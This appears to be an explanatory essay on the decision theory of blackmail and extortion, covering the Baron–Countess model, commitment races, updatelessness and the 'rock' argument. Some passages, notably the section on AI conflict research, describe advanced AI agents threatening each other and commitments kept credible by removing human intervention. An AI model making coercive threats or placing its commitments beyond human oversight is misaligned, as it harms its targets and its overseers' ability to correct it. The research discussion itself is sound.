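Suppose each party in the running case has to choose a policy without seeing the other's. The threatener either leaves the target alone or commits to demanding $100 and punishing a refusal. The table lists the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target would refuse | Target would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Committed threat | −$50, −$1,000 | $100, −$100 |

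An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own policy. If neither party chooses at random, this game has two equilibria. In one, the target would refuse to pay, so the threatener makes no threat. In the other, the threatener makes its threat and the target pays, since refusing would cost it $900 more than paying.

Refusing did better in the policy comparison because the threatener's behaviour could vary with the target's policy. A threatener can do the same calculation for its own policy. If targets adjust to that policy, threatening is worth $100 and leaving them alone is worth nothing. Each calculation is correct if the other party adjusts, but the threatener and the target can't both be the one that adjusts.

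The game isn't perfectly symmetrical, and most of the differences are bad for the target. Suppose a fraction *u* of threateners would threaten anyone, while the rest threaten only payers. Refusing then costs $1,000*u* on average and paying costs $100, so refusing is better only if *u* is below 10 percent. Committing to threats, like acquiring a taste for harm, is profitable as long as fewer than two-thirds of targets would refuse every threatener, so a threatener can profit from it even when most targets would.

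This is because a standoff costs the target twenty times as much as it costs the threatener. In the Mechanical Blackmail, publication would cost each party $1,000,000 and the demand is for $1,000, so both thresholds are about 0.1 percent.

### The Baron's advantage

In 2010, Armstrong described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a small decision theory workshop. The Baron and Countess from the story about the sandals would each lose 100 units if the Baron published their affair, and he wants 10 units for keeping quiet. He has four tactics. For each one, he assumes that the Countess will work out what he is doing, take it as given and choose her best reply.

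| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always publish | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Publish only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Publish only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses the last tactic, and the Countess pays. It doesn't matter how much publication would hurt him, because he never expects to publish. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace. One reader objected that this assumes away the hardest part, which is convincing people you would do something you clearly don't want to do. Another suggested that the Countess could pay and then blackmail him for more than she paid.

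Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron considers how the Countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she takes his tactic as given. They can't both have this advantage over each other. Armstrong pointed out that Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's Problem, where you take its rule for filling the boxes as given and choose your best reply. An agent that always responds this way gets the million dollars from Omega but also pays the Baron.

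Armstrong at first wrote that the Countess couldn't reverse positions with the Baron. A commenter replied that the workshop had reached no such conclusion. The model showed only that the Baron can blackmail a Countess designed in a particular way, and it left open whether she could improve her position. Another commenter suggested a better design, in which she acts as though she had already made whatever commitments would look best in retrospect. She would then refuse to pay anyone who wouldn't have blackmailed someone certain to refuse. She would pay people who would blackmail even someone certain to refuse, unless someone had deliberately made them that way. This is essentially the ancestry rule that Samin proposed in 2024.

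The model's sequel, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the Baron a similar advantage in a game that also allows trade. Each player can cooperate, defect or launch a nuclear attack. The Baron's most interesting tactic is to defect if the Countess cooperates and to attack if she does anything else. A Countess who takes this as given cooperates and lets him exploit her. Without nuclear weapons, the two could have used their knowledge of each other to cooperate.

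### Whether anyone commits first

Another reader of Armstrong's model thought that whoever commits first wins, so once the Baron has publicly committed to publishing, it is too late for the Countess to commit to refusing. Nesov replied that neither commits first, because an agent's source code, or more generally its nature, already determines how it would respond to every situation, including news of someone else's commitment. On this view, announcing a commitment only tells people something that was already true.

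He gave counterfactual mugging as an example, in which the agent must already be disposed to pay. Other participants objected that an agent can rewrite its own code, and that the Baron could even destroy every copy of the original. Nesov answered that the original code determined whether the Baron would do this, so anyone reading the new code should treat it as evidence about the old.

One participant drew the practical lesson that whenever you wish you could go back and commit yourself to something, you should commit to it now. A Baron who read this rule in the Countess's code would know that committing himself to blackmail wouldn't work.

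That helps the Countess only if the Baron responds to what he reads. He may just as well be someone who carries out threats against everyone, including people who would never pay. Nesov's argument removes the advantage of speed for both sides, which makes sense for distant parties with no common clock. If each party's nature is fixed from the start, so is the outcome, and that outcome could be that the threatener does the harm.

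### Researchers who study conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is interested in this problem because advanced AI systems might threaten each other. One of its researchers commented on Samin's post that it was far from clear his approach would prevent threats. A target whose strategy doesn't depend on the threatener's gives threateners a reason to leave it alone, but a threatener can also choose a strategy that doesn't depend on the target's, which gives targets a reason to give in.

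DiGiovanni (2023) develops the objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He distinguishes problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone agrees on a better outcome and needs a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, where people want different outcomes. Agents that read each other's source code can solve the first kind, as two FairBots do. But reading source code doesn't settle how to divide something when one agent insists on more than the other will give up.

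A common proposal is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. This works if the other side choose their best reply to your policy, but DiGiovanni asks why you should be confident that they will. You aren't choosing your policy as a best reply to theirs, because you don't want them to exploit you, and they may refuse to best-reply to yours for the same reason.

Being updateless doesn't solve this problem. It protects an agent from foolish commitments made before it had considered some useful fact. But two updateless agents will both ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position, including each other's demands. They are then effectively playing chicken: the more each expects the other to swerve, the more inclined it is to drive straight. Nothing guarantees that their starting beliefs about who will swerve are compatible.

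*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) traces the difficulty to a trade-off between learning about other agents and influencing them. In the game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash. But if the other driver knows this, they will drive straight on. So each driver has a reason to commit before learning anything, and even thinking about the other driver's incentives can be a disadvantage.

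Soto quotes Demski's description of two updateless agents in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this kind of competition a "commitment race". It adds that a commitment may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate such decisions to AI agents.

Soto explains why it doesn't work for an agent to learn everything and then decide which information to ignore. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent gains nothing from the information.

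DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) gives a more detailed example. Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain over some resource. Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's program on a server before he chooses his own. But anyone who looks first is probably planning to adjust, so Alice has a reason to make her program demand more from people who look. Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever there is a clash, but Alice could write hers to demand more from programs like that. If Bob is willing to risk a clash, he may prefer not to look or adjust.

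A target is in Bob's position if it wants to check whether a threatener is committed before deciding whether to refuse. It will comply with committed threateners, which gives others a reason to commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* discusses closing an information channel until you can make the commitment you want. This could show the other side that it has nothing to gain by committing early, but the other side may close its channel too.

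For these reasons, DiGiovanni doesn't think we should assume that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. They would need accurate beliefs about each other's policies, but each has a reason not to acquire them. Past behaviour may be a poor guide to these policies if the stakes used to be lower. Agents can also be rational in different ways, so each may only be good at predicting agents that reason much as it does. In the running case, a committed threatener could therefore meet a committed refuser, even though neither wants the result.

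However, DiGiovanni writes in the 2023 essay that he expects very capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He objects only to arguments that treat this as guaranteed.

### What might favour one side

The commenter from the Center suggested that targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate. All targets benefit if threats are unprofitable, so a group whose members reason alike could refuse together. In the running case, threats stop being profitable once two-thirds of targets refuse. But threateners can also share interests. When one punishes a refuser, it frightens targets that other threateners might want to threaten, much as Armstrong's extortioner frightens the other nineteen.

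A threatener can be sure of losing nothing by leaving the target alone. The target has no such option, because even its safest policy, which is to pay, can cost it $100. If both parties cared only about the worst that could happen, the threatener would make no threat and the target would be willing to pay. But that willingness would leave the target open to any threatener willing to take a little more risk.

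Soto compares committing early to betting everything on one forecast, and agents that take such large risks may die out over time. Agents that keep learning might survive longer because they avoid disastrous conflicts. But other agents might exploit them until they had lost most of their resources, and Soto doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

A party that has little to lose from conflict can more easily insist on its terms. In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni considers Yudkowsky's proposal for two agents with different ideas of fairness. If they can't agree, each offers a series of outcomes that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, so that neither gains by asking for more. For example, one agent might begin with an outcome worth 100 to each, then offer one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other. They eventually settle on an outcome that is worse than a good bargain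 but better than conflict.

Suppose Friendly, an AI that shares our values, proposes this procedure to Clippy, the paperclip-loving AI. Clippy doesn't mind conflict much and expects Friendly to back down. It also expects that if it agrees, Friendly will have less to fear from a disagreement and so will demand more. Clippy therefore declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is hard.

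Fair demands have an advantage when there is something to share. DiGiovanni expects them to be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who repeatedly divide a surplus. Each can give up a small payoff to commit to a demand, and if their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus. Past agreements become the starting point for later negotiations. When the players are patient, in some equilibria they commit to fair demands in almost every period.

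This is encouraging for trade, but its implications for extortion are less clear. The fair payment is zero if the starting point is that nobody has threatened anyone, because there is no surplus to divide. But if the starting point is the threatened harm, the parties can save $1,050 between them by avoiding it, and the threatener may claim half. Pei's players also meet repeatedly, while a target and a distant threatener may interact only once.

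Another commenter, in a separate LessWrong discussion of pre-commitments, argued that no abstract solution could favour one side, because swapping the roles reverses any example in which the target outwits the blackmailer. The commenter guessed that two very advanced agents would recognize this and meet halfway. If only one could blackmail the other, it might make half of its possible threats, and the other would give in every time. In the running case, the target would lose an average of $50 per possible threat. The commenter disliked this result, and it isn't obvious why the target should agree to it when the threatener's safe alternative leaves both at zero.

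If stubborn parties can't avoid a clash, they may be able to make it less harmful. The target could adopt a *surrogate goal*, something it deliberately comes to care about so that threateners will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Suppose the target's successor cares slightly more about an otherwise worthless monument than about a forest. A threatener would then do better to threaten the monument, and if the successor refused to give in and the threatener destroyed it, the original target would lose nothing it valued.

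*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to give language models goals of this kind. One of its prompts instructs a model to replace a threat to burn money with another threat of the same size, without changing anything else, such as its credibility. This could protect the target from some of the harm, but not from paying. The target still has to recognize a threat before it can respond correctly.

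### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has defended refusing threats by comparing a rational agent with a rock. A rock can't respond to a threat, so there is no point in threatening it. Behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent that does worse than a rock should copy it. Yudkowsky concludes that agents benefit from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

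This would explain why an agent should treat trade and extortion differently. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided, unconditional commitment can produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A trader has to make its cooperation depend on its partner's, but an agent can refuse extortion without such a condition.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) questions the argument using a game much like Armstrong's. Besides cooperating or defecting, either player can press a button marked Nuke, which lowers both players' payoffs by 100. Yudkowsky thinks nobody would have a reason to nuke a rock that always defects. The post imagines someone who does it anyway, to show other victims that turning themselves into rocks won't save them. This player is also a rock, but one that always threatens. The post asks whether you would really let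 it nuke you both, or do the sensible thing and give in.

Yudkowsky's exception seems to cover this player, who accepts a loss to punish people for behaving like rocks. But the player isn't acting out of spite. Anyone with enough other victims could have the same motive, so it matters how much the punisher loses by carrying out the punishment.

Suppose the other payoffs are the same as in the running trade example, where mutual cooperation is worth two units to each side and exploiting a cooperator is worth three. The threatener then gains one unit more from each victim who gives in than from a trading partner, so it needs a hundred such victims to make up for nuking one rock. In the running extortion example, one payment of $100 covers the cost of punishing two refusers. A rock is therefore fairly safe in the nuclear game, but much less safe from an extortioner when others are watching.

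A threatener can also use the same reasoning against the target. In the discussion of Samin's post, a participant imagined a rock with "$9" painted on it dividing $10 with an agent. Like the program in Slepnev's game, an agent that takes the demand as given settles for $1. Samin's graded response prevents this by accepting with a probability slightly below 5/9, which leaves the rock with less than $5 on average. But if both players are $9 rocks, neither gets anything, so being a rock is profitable only while other players aren't rocks.

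An agent that ignored all threats would also ignore ones we might want it to take seriously. Another forum writer saw a tension between Yudkowsky's advice to ignore threats and his support for deterrence, since one party can see another's deterrent as a threat. A bank that promises to blow itself up if anyone robs it is trying to deter robbers with a threat it would regret carrying out, but robbers who ignore threats, as the rock does, will rob it anyway.

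### Can a decision theory derive the difference?

Nesov's hypothesis in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* is that "blackmail" is only a feeling that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, the word names a conclusion, and a decision theory can't use it as a premise. One commenter called the idea clever but thought it left the main question unanswered. We would still need to know why a decision procedure would judge cooperation to be a mistake in these cases, and whether those cases have anything else in common.

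A comment in the same thread tried to answer this by comparing blackmail to addiction. You would prefer not to be addicted at all. If you are addicted, you would rather take the drug than go without, but taking it today keeps you addicted tomorrow. Resisting blackmail is like having a mechanism that makes you go without. If being addicted were good, you would gain nothing from such a mechanism, and the situation would feel like trade.

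This gives the usual answers for extortion and trade without mentioning rights or a default. It also shows that the hard part is a threatener that has decided to threaten its targets regardless. The drug comparison fits a threatener that adjusts to its targets but not this one, because a drug doesn't decide to addict you in the hope that you will stop resisting.

The existing derivations have a similar limit. Soares and Fallenstein's program can prove that refusing is best in Retro Blackmail because the problem specifies that the researcher blackmails only agents that would pay. If the researcher were also choosing a policy and trying to influence the program's choice, the proof would need another premise to show that the researcher would back down.

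In a comment on Samin's post, Wei Dai asked whether anyone could state this kind of decision theory precisely enough to derive the outcomes Samin recommended. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem. Samin said he would be moderately surprised if such a theory found a better policy than his. *Decision theory*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserves a passage that calls some of the theory's expected results "folk theorems", which ought to be provable one day but can't yet be stated in a suitable framework.

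A participant in *Which decision theory should we use?* wrote that there was still no general solution for games between unequal players who can't transfer value to each other, and was very sceptical that any single-player decision theory would provide one. Acausal extortion is often such a game, because the threatener and the target have different options and may not care about any of the same things.

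It is also hard to agree on what counts as success. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes writers for claiming that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. It proposes structural equation models, a standard statistical tool for representing cause and effect, as a common foundation. One problem it mentions is XOR blackmail, which has the same structure as the scandal letter in Evidential Blackmail.

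DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint about a 2014 argument that updateless decision theory succeeds more than its rivals. Success in that argument means doing best on average from the agent's earlier point of view, which is exactly what an updateless agent tries to do. People who accept this definition can still disagree about extortion, because the average depends on which threateners the agent expects to meet. In the running case, refusing does better if fewer than one in ten threateners would threaten a known refuser. If half would, refusing costs $500 on average and paying costs $100.
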